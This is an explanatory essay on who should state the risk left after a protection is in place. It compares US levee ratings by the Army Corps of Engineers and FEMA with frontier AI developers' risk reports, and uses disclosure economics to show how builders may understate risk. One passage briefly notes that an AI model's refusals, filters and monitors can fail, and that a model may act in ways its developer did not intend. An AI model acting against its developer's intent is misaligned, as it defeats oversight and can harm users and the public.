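# Who should state residual risk: the builder of a protection or an independent party

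## Residual risk, and the parties who can state it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a protection is in place, including the chance that it fails or that events exceed it. The term is common in flood engineering, where the protection is often a levee, an earth embankment or concrete wall that keeps floodwater off low ground. Two federal agencies do most of the national work on American levees. The Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps) built many of them, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the flood hazard and runs the federal flood insurance program. The Corps and FEMA's *National Levee Safety Guidelines* (2024) reports about 24,000 miles of levees, with more than 23 million people behind them.

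Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, raises the same problem. Developers add safeguards to a model, and someone then has to tell governments, customers and the public how much risk remains. The builder of a protection usually knows the most about it, and also has the most to lose from an unfavorable answer.

### What a levee leaves behind

A large enough flood can run over any levee, and a levee may break before the water reaches its top. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) lists four ways for water to reach the land behind a levee: the levee can break ("breach") while the river is still below the top; water can run over the top and then break the levee; water can run over the top without breaking it; or a gate or pump can malfunction or be operated incorrectly. FEMA's *Levee Risk and Mitigation* adds flooding from water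 that collects on the land side because the levee keeps it from draining.

The harm from any of these depends on what lies behind the levee. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *The Sponsor's Guide to the USACE Levee Safety Program* (2018) compares two levees in equally good condition that face the same floods, one in front of a farmer's field and one in front of a small city. The city's levee carries the higher risk, although a person behind either one has the same chance of being in a flood. Residual risk can therefore rise even if the levee doesn't change. New houses behind it raise the losses, and new development upstream sends more rainwater into the river, as the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) points out.

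### Putting a number on it

The usual measure is an average yearly loss. For each route by which the protection can fail, multiply the chance of it happening in a year (p) by the loss that would follow (L), then add up the results:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Insurers call this average the pure premium, and they add their costs, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. The National Research Council describes how FEMA's insurance program used to calculate the average by water level instead of by failure route, multiplying the chance of the water reaching each height by the damage at that height and adding the results. FEMA now uses computer models to calculate an average yearly loss for each building.

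A hypothetical levee stands in front of a small city. Its top is at the level of a flood with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. For simplicity, floodwater reaches the city by at most one route in a year.

| Route | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach before the water reaches the top | 0.2% | $800 million | $1.6 million |
| Overtopping, then breach | 0.4% | $900 million | $3.6 million |
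| Malfunction of a gate or pump | 0.5% | $40 million | $0.2 million |
| Overtopping without breach | 0.6% | $150 million | $0.9 million |
| All routes | 1.7% | | $6.3 million |

In most years the city loses nothing, and in a very bad one it loses $900 million.

The total depends on what the speaker counts. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Key USACE Flood Risk Management Terms* (2015) collects ten different definitions of residual risk from the agency's documents. One from 2007 covers events that exceed the stresses a project can meet. Someone who takes that to mean only floods above the top of the levee would report $4.5 million a year for the invented city. A definition from 2010 adds levee failure, so the total includes the other two routes and comes to the full $6.3 million a year.

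The Corps uses a separate term, "levee risk" or "incremental risk", for the part of the risk that comes from the levee itself. The white paper *Flood Risk and Concepts for a National Flood Risk* calculates it by subtracting from the total the risk of flooding that would happen even if the levee never broke. Water would still flow over an unbreakable levee of the same height in 1 percent of years. Each such flood would cost $150 million, which averages $1.5 million a year and leaves a levee risk of $4.8 million a year. All three figures come from the same table and are calculated correctly, but a resident who hears only one can't tell which it is.

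An average also hides the difference between many small losses and one catastrophe, so the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers looks at deaths separately. Its guideline for the most exposed person is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and it applies a further test to events that could kill many people at once. If a breach could kill 1,000 or more people but has an estimated chance of 1 in a million or less per year, Corps policy calls for close scrutiny before anyone accepts the risk, because methods for estimating such small chances are limited.

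Small yearly chances add up over the time people spend in a house. Engineers long called the flood with a 1 percent yearly chance the "100-year flood", which many people take to mean a flood that comes once a century. The chance of avoiding such a flood for thirty years, the length of a common mortgage, is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one is 26 percent. According to the National Research Council, a levee that can just handle the 1 percent flood has the same 26 percent chance of overtopping within thirty years, not counting breaches and faulty gates. In the invented city, where all routes together give a 1.7 percent chance of flooding each year, the chance over thirty years is about 40 percent.

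The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but a changing climate and new building upstream make that doubtful. The phrase "100-year flood" is still widely used, although a 1994 U.S. Army Corps of Engineers regulation ruled out that phrase and similar ones in the agency's reports, according to the agency's glossary.

### The AI counterpart, and where the comparison is weak

The protection around an AI model includes training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of its use, and limits on who can reach or copy it. Residual risk is the harm still possible with all of these in place. The ways the levee can fail have rough equivalents here. A user may have more skill and patience than the designers planned for, much as a flood may rise higher than the levee. A filter may miss a request well within the range it was designed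 to catch, as a levee may break before the water reaches its top. Staff may misconfigure a monitor. The model may also cause harm by acting in ways its developer did not intend, which has no good parallel in a river.

The formula applies to AI in principle, but its terms are harder to estimate. Levee engineers have long records of river levels, the physics of water and soil is well settled, and a levee usually changes little in the year after an inspection. AI developers release new models within months, so evidence about one model goes out of date quickly, and the record of serious failures is short. Unlike floods, misuse involves people who look for a model's weak spots. Engineers can also map the land behind a levee, but nobody can mark out the people an AI system might harm in a similar way.

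But the levee record is less complete than this contrast suggests. Before 2007, no federal agency even had authority to inventory levees. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonfederal Levee Safety* (2023) reports that the national database covers almost 25,000 miles of levees, while there may be 100,000 miles of nonfederal levees. When FEMA rebuilt its insurance pricing, it wanted five kinds of data on each levee, such as its height profile and its chance of breach. FEMA's *Levees in Risk Rating 2.0* (2022) reports that only about 20 percent of the levee systems in the database had all five, though those systems protected about 60 percent of the buildings behind levees. For the rest, FEMA used other national datasets or assumed a value.

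Flood maps have similar gaps. The title of Fortune's *About 6 million more U.S. homes are at risk of flooding* (2026) gives one estimate of how many at-risk homes FEMA's maps miss. Some of the maps are two decades old, and even updated ones are typically based on past floods.

Statements about levee risk and AI risk both rely on judgement, but those about AI rely on it far more, and nobody should apply a levee's failure rates to a model. The levee case can still provide a long public history of organisations that had to state how much risk remained, some of them about their own work.

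### The parties

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers is the federal government's main levee builder. It is responsible for about 1,600 levees, which it inspects and rates for risk (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Levee Safety Technical Center of Expertise Establishment*, 2026). It still runs some of the older ones. Since the late 1980s, it has handed the levees it builds to local bodies, which also pay 35 percent of the construction cost (Congressional Research Service, *Levee Safety and Risk*, 2017).

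The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers counted more than 2,000 of these local sponsors in 2018. Over half were levee districts, drainage districts or other water authorities, and about 15 percent were cities and counties. They cut the grass, test the pumps and close the gates. No federal agency has the power to regulate the safety of nonfederal levees, and only a few states regulate it.

FEMA draws flood maps and also runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which makes it an insurer. It stresses that it does not build, own or certify levees. It decides whether to accept an engineer's signed finding that a levee meets the federal criteria, and draws the flood map accordingly.

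In AI, developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the models and most of the safeguards. They hold the training records and usage logs, and some publish risk reports that argue for their own estimate of the danger.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or review a developer's claims. They are separate from the developer, but they generally need its agreement to see anything an ordinary customer cannot.

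Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ technical staff to test models and advise ministers and officials. Their duty is to the public, though they too may depend on developers for early access.

Insurers sell cover against losses that AI systems cause. They have to price the risk, and they lose money if they set the price too low.

The closest match in AI to the local sponsor, though not an exact one, is a business that builds a developer's model into its own product and runs it day to day.

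### Four jobs in one statement

Stating residual risk involves gathering the facts, judging what they imply, signing the conclusion and publishing it. One party can do all four jobs, but several parties often share them.

When the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers assesses a levee, the sponsor supplies photographs, maps and the history of past floods, walks the levee with the inspectors and sits on the assessment team. The Corps leads the assessment and issues the rating in its own name. It then posts a summary in a public database, while the sponsor decides how to tell the community. Sponsors can also see the detailed assessment and inspection results, but residents get only the summary. The Corps says this is to protect sensitive security information.

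For flood maps, the levee's owner assembles the documents, a registered professional engineer signs and seals them, and FEMA publishes the result. Even if the finding is sound, residents may not learn what risk remains behind an accepted levee, because FEMA is not required to show it on the map. Congress has considered bills that would mandate this, but the Congressional Research Service reported that none had become law as of 2023.

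FEMA sets flood insurance premiums, but for many levees it relies on the Corps' estimates of overtopping and breach, so an error in those estimates affects the premiums.

An AI developer can do all four jobs itself. It can also give its test results to an outsider to judge, or let an outsider run tests while the developer keeps the final say over what is published. Who publishes the figures matters even when the figures are the same, because trust in the messenger strongly affects how people receive news of a risk, according to the National Research Council.

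### What independence means

People often call an examiner independent because it is a separate organisation. That is a weak test. Independence means freedom from the examined party in four respects:

- **Money:** who pays for the examination, and whether the examiner needs the next contract.
- **Selection:** who picks the examiner, and who can replace it with a more agreeable one.
- **Access:** whether the examiner can see what it needs to see, or only what the examined party chooses to show.
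- **Editing:** who can change, delay or withhold the findings.

A party can have some of these and lack others. An engineer hired by a levee district may have full access to the site and full control over the wording of the finding, but the district chose and pays the engineer. An AI evaluator funded by charitable grants may be independent of the developer but have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. The Corps receives no fee from a sponsor for giving a good rating, but it may be rating a levee that it designed.

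The power to edit a review includes the power to stop it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, planned to review the national levee safety guidelines. The US Army Corps of Engineers and FEMA lead the program that produces those guidelines. On March 26, 2025, the Corps told the National Academies to end all work on the review. No final product came out, according to the National Academies' *Review of the National Levee Safety Guidelines* page.

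## Why the speaker's interests shape the statement

In the early 1980s, economists found that when others can check a party's statement about itself, under some conditions it gains nothing by hiding what looks bad. When nobody can check the statement, the party may be unable to convey an exact figure even if it wants to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into models where speakers can withhold facts but not lie, and models where nobody can verify what they say.

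Statements about residual risk combine facts that can be checked with estimates that can't be checked directly. A surveyor can measure a levee's height, but nobody can directly check whether its annual chance of breach is 0.2 percent or 1 percent.

### When silence gives the answer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it, print something vaguer or print nothing, but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by printing "at least seven". They take a blank box to be empty. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to print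 the true number.

The same reasoning works for risk. Suppose five builders each have one levee, with average yearly losses of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. Residents know the five figures but not which belongs to whom, and every builder wants to look as safe as possible. If all stay silent, residents assume the average, $3 million, so the builders at $1 million and $2 million gain by publishing. Residents then assume $4 million for the other three, so the builder at $3 million publishes too. That leaves an average of $4.5 million for the last two, so the builder at $4 million publishes. Only the builder at $5 million is still silent, and everyone can work out its figure, a result economists call unravelling.

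Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer does best to be extremely suspicious of anything missing, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If unravelling worked for levees and AI models, the builder could safely report on its own work. Grossman distinguishes laws that forbid lying from laws that require particular disclosures. Where unravelling works, the ban on lying is enough.

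### Where unravelling fails for residual risk

Unravelling requires that others can check the facts, and that the audience knows the speaker has them, can take them all in, and is suspicious of omissions. Each of these conditions is doubtful for residual risk.

Statements of residual risk are difficult to check because failures are rare. A levee with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of breach has a 98 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a levee with five times that yearly chance still has a 90 percent chance. Residents therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about which one they live behind. Broad assurances are even harder to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify that because "best" isn't specific enough, and the same is true of a claim that a levee is "safe."

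Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check a quality, sellers can offer a warranty against something buyers can see, such as a car breaking down. Rational buyers will then treat anything less than full cover as an attempt to mislead them. But his proof assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the seller's product. A levee's chance of breach also depends on how the local sponsor maintains it, and an AI model's chance of causing harm depends partly on who uses it. A builder may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which makes its warranty worth less than it seems.

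Few people can read a full engineering file or every test of an AI model. Milgrom studied a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and found an equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the seller always shows the most favourable parts. A buyer who understands this assumes that the hidden results are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer runs forty tests and summarises five, a careful reader should likewise assume that the other thirty-five were no better than the weakest of the five. The reader can do this only if they know that forty tests were run. Milgrom points out that his main result depends on the buyer being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

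Silence is also hard to interpret when the speaker may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors can't be sure they have it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, but one with a bad result says nothing and looks the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive.

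A calculation shows how much this can hide. Put risk on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let q be the share of builders that have assessed their levees. An assessed builder can publish its true figure or stay silent, and an unassessed one can only stay silent. Builders publish if their risk is below a threshold T, which is also what the audience infers from silence:

T = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

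If three-quarters of builders have made an assessment, T is 0.67. Half of the silent builders then have no assessment, and the other half are hiding a bad one. If a builder knows its risk is 0.95 but stays silent, readers will estimate it at 0.67. Even if 99 percent of builders have made an assessment, those that know their risk is above 0.91 gain by staying silent.

Data on most levees are incomplete, so a resident can't tell whether a missing figure means bad news or that no one has studied the levee. Outsiders often don't know which tests an AI developer has run, either. A rule that made developers list every test, including those with no published result, would make it much harder to hide bad results by leaving them out.

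An audience may be too trusting even when it knows the speaker has the facts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which one player chose whether to disclose private information and the other acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. When the researchers asked senders how they expected receivers to act, the answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback.

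Suppose that residents in the five-builder example always assume a silent builder's risk is the overall average of $3 million. Unravelling then stops after the first step. The builders at $4 million and $5 million never publish, and residents estimate their average risk at $3 million, a third below the true figure of $4.5 million.

The finding about feedback matters most here because residual risk gives people so little feedback. Someone who buys a box of apples can count them the same day. In the previous section's invented city, where the chance of flooding is 1.7 percent a year, the average wait for a flood is almost 60 years.

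### When nobody can check the statement

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows more than the audience and makes claims the audience can't verify. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

In the standard example, the true risk m can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows it. The audience hears a message and chooses a level of precaution, y. It wants y to equal m. A speaker who wants the risk to look lower prefers m − b, where b is the speaker's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

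Audience's loss = (y − m)²

Speaker's loss = (y − (m − b))²

The disagreement can be mild. With a bias of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.60, the speaker wants precautions of 0.55, not zero.

Even so, the speaker can't credibly report exact figures. If the audience believed every number, the speaker would report 0.55 when the risk was 0.60. An audience that expected this would add 0.05 to whatever it heard, the speaker would subtract more to compensate, and the numbers would become meaningless. The speaker can still credibly report which broad band the risk lies in, and the audience then takes the middle of that band as its estimate.

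The borders have to fall where the speaker has no reason to cheat. If the risk lies exactly on a border, the speaker must be equally content with the response to the band below and the response to the band above. Call three neighbouring borders a₁, a₂ and a₃. The two responses are (a₁ + a₂)/2 and (a₂ + a₃)/2, and the speaker's preferred level, a₂ − b, has to lie halfway between them. Rearranging gives:

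a₃ = 2a₂ − a₁ − 4b

Each band is therefore 4b narrower than the one below it. Dean (2017) derives the same rule in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*.

With a bias of 0.05, each band is 0.2 narrower than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, three bands fill the scale when w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.53. A fourth band would need a negative width.

| Message | True risk it covers | Audience's response |
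|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

"Low" covers more than half the scale. A community with a risk of 0.50 hears the same word as one with a risk of 0.05, and takes only about half the precautions it needs. Communities at the bottom of the band take more precautions than they need, so the audience is right on average, but that doesn't help the communities near the top.

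A larger bias b allows fewer messages, because the scale can hold n bands only if 2b × n × (n − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias | Most messages possible | What the lowest message covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, one message covers everything, and the audience learns nothing from it.

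The speaker loses from this too. Averaged over all levels of risk, its loss is about 0.018 with three messages, but would be 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the truth and the audience believed it. So before it knows the level of risk, a mildly biased builder has a selfish reason to accept a check it can't control.

### What this means for risk labels

If the party that assigns risk labels has a bias of 0.05 and nobody checks its work, a five-label scale can convey at most three distinct levels of risk. This limit doesn't depend on how the labels are worded, and Dean notes that speakers could use the names of football teams instead.

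Numerical definitions of risk labels work only if someone else can check the estimate behind the label. Suppose a rule divides the scale into five equal bands, from "very low" for 0 to 0.2 up to "very high" for 0.8 to 1, and the audience takes each label at face value. A builder with a risk of 0.22 wants a response of 0.17. "Very low" produces a response of 0.1 and "low" produces 0.3, so the builder picks "very low", which is closer. Every builder whose risk is less than 0.05 above a border also picks the lower label, so one levee in five gets a label that is too low. Once the audience notices, it stops taking the labels at face value. "Very low" in an AI developer's report needs an outside check for the same reason.

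The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the bias of a levee builder or an AI developer on a scale like this. The example also assumes that every level of risk is equally likely and that losses grow with the square of the error, though *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) extends the analysis of small biases to more general cases. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such bands exist, and the theorem stands. Three messages is the best case for a bias of 0.05, and there is always another equilibrium in which the audience ignores the speaker.

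### Reasons to overstate

Some speakers gain when a risk looks larger. A levee district that competes for repair money has a reason to describe its levee as dangerous. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a similar case in which a lobbyist knows how well a program works and wants legislators to fund it. The lobbyist may win their support by sharing some of that knowledge, but sharing all of it may expose defects and reduce the funding.

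Dickhaut and colleagues also calculate the bands for a speaker with an upward bias of 0.05. The borders fall at 0.13 and 0.47, a mirror image of the earlier case. "High" is now vague, covering more than half the scale, while "low" is fairly precise. The audience therefore needs to know the direction of the speaker's bias to interpret a label.

In the next case, the disagreement grows with the risk, and the speaker wants a response 3 percent larger than the true risk calls for. Very small risks cause almost no disagreement, so the speaker can describe them precisely. But all risks from about 0.71 to 1 stay in a single band, however many bands there are below it. Here even a slight tendency to exaggerate makes the speaker least informative about the largest risks.

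Fear of blame can push an estimate up even when no money is at stake. Suppose an official thinks a levee's yearly chance of breach is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, a range whose middle is 0.5 percent. If the official expects nine times as much blame for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, the safest figure to give is 0.82 percent, which has a 90 percent chance of being at or above the truth. The official can defend that figure as cautious, but a reader who takes it for a best estimate will overestimate the risk. If other officials report best estimates, repair money may also go to the wrong levee.

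Firms that sell risk assessments have reasons both to overstate risk and to understate it. Public alarm brings them business, but a paying client may want a reassuring result. AI developers may also have reasons to do either. A low estimate makes it easier to release a model, while a high one can make the model look powerful or strengthen the case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

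The same speaker can also overstate the risk to one audience and understate it to another. A levee district may want the risk to look high in a grant application and low to prospective home buyers. Comparing the two statements is an easy check that requires no engineering.

Hearing from speakers with opposite interests doesn't always solve the problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one speaker may reveal less because another is also revealing information, which can leave the audience worse off with more speakers. A critic of a levee or an AI model adds most when they have their own access to the evidence and the resources to publish it.

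### Four forms of understatement

A speaker can understate residual risk by giving a false figure, omitting unfavorable facts, using a vague label or being sincerely optimistic. These can look alike to an outsider, but a remedy for one may not address another.

If a builder calculates that the invented city's full average loss is $6.3 million a year but publishes $4.5 million as the total, the published figure is false. The remedy is to penalize lying and let an examiner see and repeat the calculations. Without that access, the penalty is unlikely to deter anyone.

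The same builder could truthfully publish $4.5 million as the average loss from floods higher than the levee, and leave out losses from early breaches and faulty gates. A law against lying wouldn't cover the omission. To prevent it, someone other than the builder would need to list the required items in advance. The builder would then have to give an estimate for each item or state that it has none, and an examiner would need enough access to confirm that nothing is missing.

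A list of required items won't help much if the builder can answer each one with a vague label, such as calling the city's risk "low". The audience needs the risk as a number, the range of uncertainty around it and a check by someone with a different interest.

Sincere optimism is harder to deal with because the speaker believes the figure. An engineer who honestly puts the chance of an early breach at 0.05 percent instead of 0.2 percent will report a total of $5.1 million. A threat of punishment won't change this, and an examiner who only checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. A second estimate might reveal the error if it comes from people who had no part in the design and don't start from the builder's assumptions. Comparing the builder's past estimates with what later happened also helps, although this takes a long time when the events are rare.

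Optimism can arise even when every estimate is unbiased. Milgrom explains the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the prize's value. Choosing the safest-looking design has a similar effect. Suppose a builder compares five designs that all have a true yearly chance of failure of 0.3 percent, and its estimates are typically off by 0.1 percentage points in either direction. If it chooses the design with the lowest estimate and publishes that figure, the figure will on average be about 0.18 percent, which is 40 percent too low. A fresh estimate of the chosen design, made without using the old one, removes this error.

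Kartik and colleagues also proved that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, toward their own starting view. This result can help distinguish optimism from concealment. A builder that sincerely believes its levee or model is safe should expect a good test to win over doubters. If it refuses a cheap, informative test, its professed confidence is harder to believe, although it may have other reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or security details.

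## The Army Corps of Engineers on its own levees

When the Corps rates a levee, it is usually judging its own design and a local sponsor's maintenance. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *A Summary of Risks and Benefits Associated With the USACE Levee Portfolio* (2018) counts about 2,220 levee systems in the agency's safety program. Roughly 1,530 are federal projects that local sponsors run, and the Corps designed and built most of them. The Corps runs another 190. Local bodies built and run the remaining 500, which are in the program because they qualify for federal repairs after a flood.

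A bad rating can reflect on the Corps, on the sponsor or on neither, since new houses behind a sound levee also raise the risk. The Corps has a reputation to protect, which could lead it to understate the risk, but it also plans and builds repairs, which could lead it to overstate the risk. In 2018 it estimated that dealing with the risk from these levees would cost about $21 billion, within a range of $6.5 billion to $38 billion. Its incentives alone don't show whether its ratings will be too low or too high.

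### From inspection to rating

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers told sponsors in 2018 to expect three kinds of inspection. A routine inspection, every year or two, is a visual check of the levee's condition and upkeep. A periodic inspection, every five to ten years, also compares the levee with current design criteria and comes with a risk assessment. Special inspections follow floods, earthquakes and alterations.

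The inspectors depend heavily on the sponsors. Allen (2026), in *The line between water and home*, reports that the Corps' Louisville District has 15 levee safety specialists for 57 levee systems, and that the sponsors who walk them every day know the levees' weak spots and history.

The Corps assesses levee risk at three levels of detail. A screening uses existing data and engineering judgement to compare levees quickly. A semi-quantitative assessment examines the ways a levee could fail and estimates the risk to the nearest power of ten. A quantitative assessment calculates the probability and consequences of a breach. Most levees in the program had received at least a screening by 2018, and the Corps reserves the more detailed methods for levees where the risk or the uncertainty looks high.

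The Corps uses the assessment to give a levee a Levee Safety Action Classification (LSAC) from 1 (very high risk) to 5 (very low risk), or "no verdict" if it has too little information. Sponsors take part in the inspection and the assessment and can see the detailed results. They also review the final findings and help the Corps write the public summary, which covers the size of the risk and its main causes. So the two parties responsible for most levees, the builder and the operator, write the only account of the assessment that residents can see.

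The Corps bases a levee's rating mainly on the danger to life and leaves out flooding that runs over the levee without breaking it. In the invented city from the first section, such flooding accounts for about a third of the yearly chance of a flood and a seventh of the average loss. The Corps calculates this risk and reports it to the sponsor, but a resident who knows only the rating doesn't know about it.

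The Corps assigns the label by comparing a levee with the others in its program, so "low" means low for a Corps levee. In 2018 the riskiest levee posed 10 million times the risk of the least risky one. No levee was rated "very low," because the Corps was concentrating on finding the dangerous ones. Four labels covered the whole range, and even if they had divided it evenly, each would have covered more than a fiftyfold difference in risk.

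Some of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' methods push risk ratings up. When the evidence is uncertain, the rating reflects the worst likely scenario for loss of life. The Corps also assumes that most levees will breach if water runs over them. By 2018, water had overtopped about 500 levees in the program, and the Corps knew of breaches at about 100 of them. The assumption may still be prudent, because surviving a shallow or short overtopping is little evidence that a levee would survive a severe one, but the resulting ratings are not best estimates.

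Low ratings usually have weaker evidence behind them than high ones. At most of the levees with high and very high ratings, people had seen the problem during a flood. Only 29 percent of the assessments behind low ratings relied on such direct observation. For nearly 40 percent of all levees in the program, the flood data were more than 20 years old.

### The 2007 list

The Corps published inspection results before it had risk ratings to publish. At the start of February 2007, it named 122 levees with "unacceptable" maintenance in 27 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Repairs to nation's levees will be costly* (2007) reports that the Corps released the list in response to freedom-of-information requests from news organizations.

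The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers did not mention those requests in its press release. It explained that it had finished notifying the levees' owners first. Major General Don Riley, its director of civil works, called it "prudent and proper" to speak to owners before giving the information to the national media. Owners had three months to submit a plan and a year to fix the problems.

Telling the owner first is defensible, because an owner who understands the fault can answer residents' questions and begin repairs. But it meant that the residents, who were the people in danger, heard last.

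The list covered only a narrow part of the risk. Inspectors had looked for animal burrows, erosion, trees, faulty culverts and floodwalls that had moved, and a blocked access road could also result in a poor rating. They had not reviewed structural weaknesses. Claims Journal reported that Riley could not say how many people lived behind the 122 levees and gave no estimate of repair costs. Corps officials in Kansas City said one listed levee, near Bartley, Nebraska, was no longer under federal control.

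No Louisiana levee appeared on the list, 17 months after floodwalls collapsed in New Orleans. Riley told reporters that none of the Mississippi River levees in the state showed deficiencies and that those around New Orleans would be adequate once current work was complete. A clean maintenance record gave little reassurance there, because poor maintenance had not caused the worst canal wall failures.

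Local owners were responsible for most of the faults on the list. An agency can be frank about other people's upkeep without revealing anything about its own designs, and the 2007 inspections were not meant to find design errors.

### The 2018 portfolio report

The 2018 report disclosed much more. It combined the chance of a breach with the consequences, and it covered the levees the Corps had built as well as those it only inspected. The Corps had rated 73 percent of the levees in the program. It reported that 13 percent were at moderate risk or above, with more than 8 million people living or working behind them.

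The report gives the counts behind those percentages, so a reader can check them.

| Rating | Levees | Share of all 2,220 levees | Share of the 1,626 rated levees | People behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high or high | 76 | 3% | 5% | 5 million |
| Moderate | 206 | 9% | 13% | 3.1 million |
| Low | 1,344 | 61% | 83% | 1.4 million |
| Very low | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |
| No rating yet | About 594 | 27% | | Not stated |

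The 13 percent figure is a share of all levees, including those the Corps had not yet rated. Among rated levees, 17 percent were at moderate risk or above. The Corps had assessed the most populated areas first and expected the remaining levees to be safer, so the share once all levees were rated would probably fall between the two figures.

But the detailed chapters mix the two ways of counting. They put high and very high risk levees at less than 4 percent of the total and moderate risk levees at about 9 percent, which are shares of all levees, but low risk levees at about 83 percent of the portfolio, which is a share of rated levees. A reader who combines the three figures will think the levees are safer than they are by either count. The error looks careless, since the same report elsewhere puts the low risk group at 60 percent, but a reviewer from outside the agency might have caught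 it.

A count of levees also gives a farm levee the same weight as one that protects a city. Nearly three-quarters of the program's 11 million people were behind the 13 percent of levees at moderate risk or above. To its credit, the Corps published both figures in the same summary, since the 13 percent figure alone would have made the risk seem much smaller.

The Corps wrote that it had only recently begun to share risk assessments with sponsors and other local officials, and that there may be "a reluctance to share risk information with the public" when nobody has identified an immediate, workable solution. It did not say whose reluctance it meant. It may have meant that of its own staff, that of the sponsors, who decide how to inform their communities, or both.

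This motive differs from the ones in the previous section. An official may hold back a bad rating because they sincerely believe it would frighten people who can do nothing about it. The effect on residents is the same as if the official were protecting a reputation, and it is worst for those behind the levees that are hardest to fix.

### Whether a rating should wait for a remedy

Seven months after the report appeared, Senators John Barrasso and Tom Carper submitted a statement to accompany a water infrastructure bill. They wrote that the bill's Senate managers were concerned that the Corps was publicizing LSAC ratings without solutions for each levee and estimates of their cost. The statement appears in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2018), a transcript of a day's debate that was mostly about health insurance.

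They quoted the passage about reluctance and asked the Corps to "immediately rectify this shortfall", meaning the lack of remedies. They wanted the Corps to work with sponsors on repairs and cost estimates and to produce these along with the ratings. They also asked it to seek outside peer review of how reliable and useful the whole rating process was.

The managers had a point about usefulness. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Flood Risk General Information* predicts that sponsors, local leaders and the public will all ask what happens now when a new assessment is released. A town may not have the money to act on the answer. In 2007 the city engineer of Woonsocket, Rhode Island, admitted that the city's two listed levees had been poorly maintained but said it could not afford the $1.5 million repair.

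The argument for waiting is much weaker for residents, who can respond to a bad rating by buying insurance or planning a route out years before a levee district can raise money for a new wall. In its rating table, the Corps recommends flood insurance at every level of risk, including very low, and calls for current evacuation plans at every level from low upward. The 2018 report estimates that better evacuation plans, warnings and public outreach would cost about $300 million, less than 2 percent of the $21 billion total.

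Withholding a levee's risk rating until a remedy is ready would also give builders and sponsors a reason to delay. A dispute over who should pay, or which repair to choose, could keep the rating from the public for years. The better rule is to publish the rating as soon as it is ready, with whatever advice exists, and add repair options later.

In December 2020 Congress adopted part of what the managers had asked for. The law, now in *Title 33* of the U.S. Code, requires the Corps to identify each levee's engineering and maintenance deficiencies, recommend remedies and consult the non-federal parties. If the owner of a non-federal levee asks, the Corps must also estimate the costs. The law does not require the Corps to finish this work before it rates a levee. In *Development of the National Levee Safety Program*, a 2022 letter, 34 levee owners and operators complained that they saw no sign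 of the Corps carrying out the provision.

### Current ratings and public access

By November 2024, the Corps had assessed 97 percent of the levees in its program, according to *Levees* (2025), a chapter of the American Society of Civil Engineers' report card on US infrastructure. Nationwide, only about 31 percent of levee systems had an assessment.

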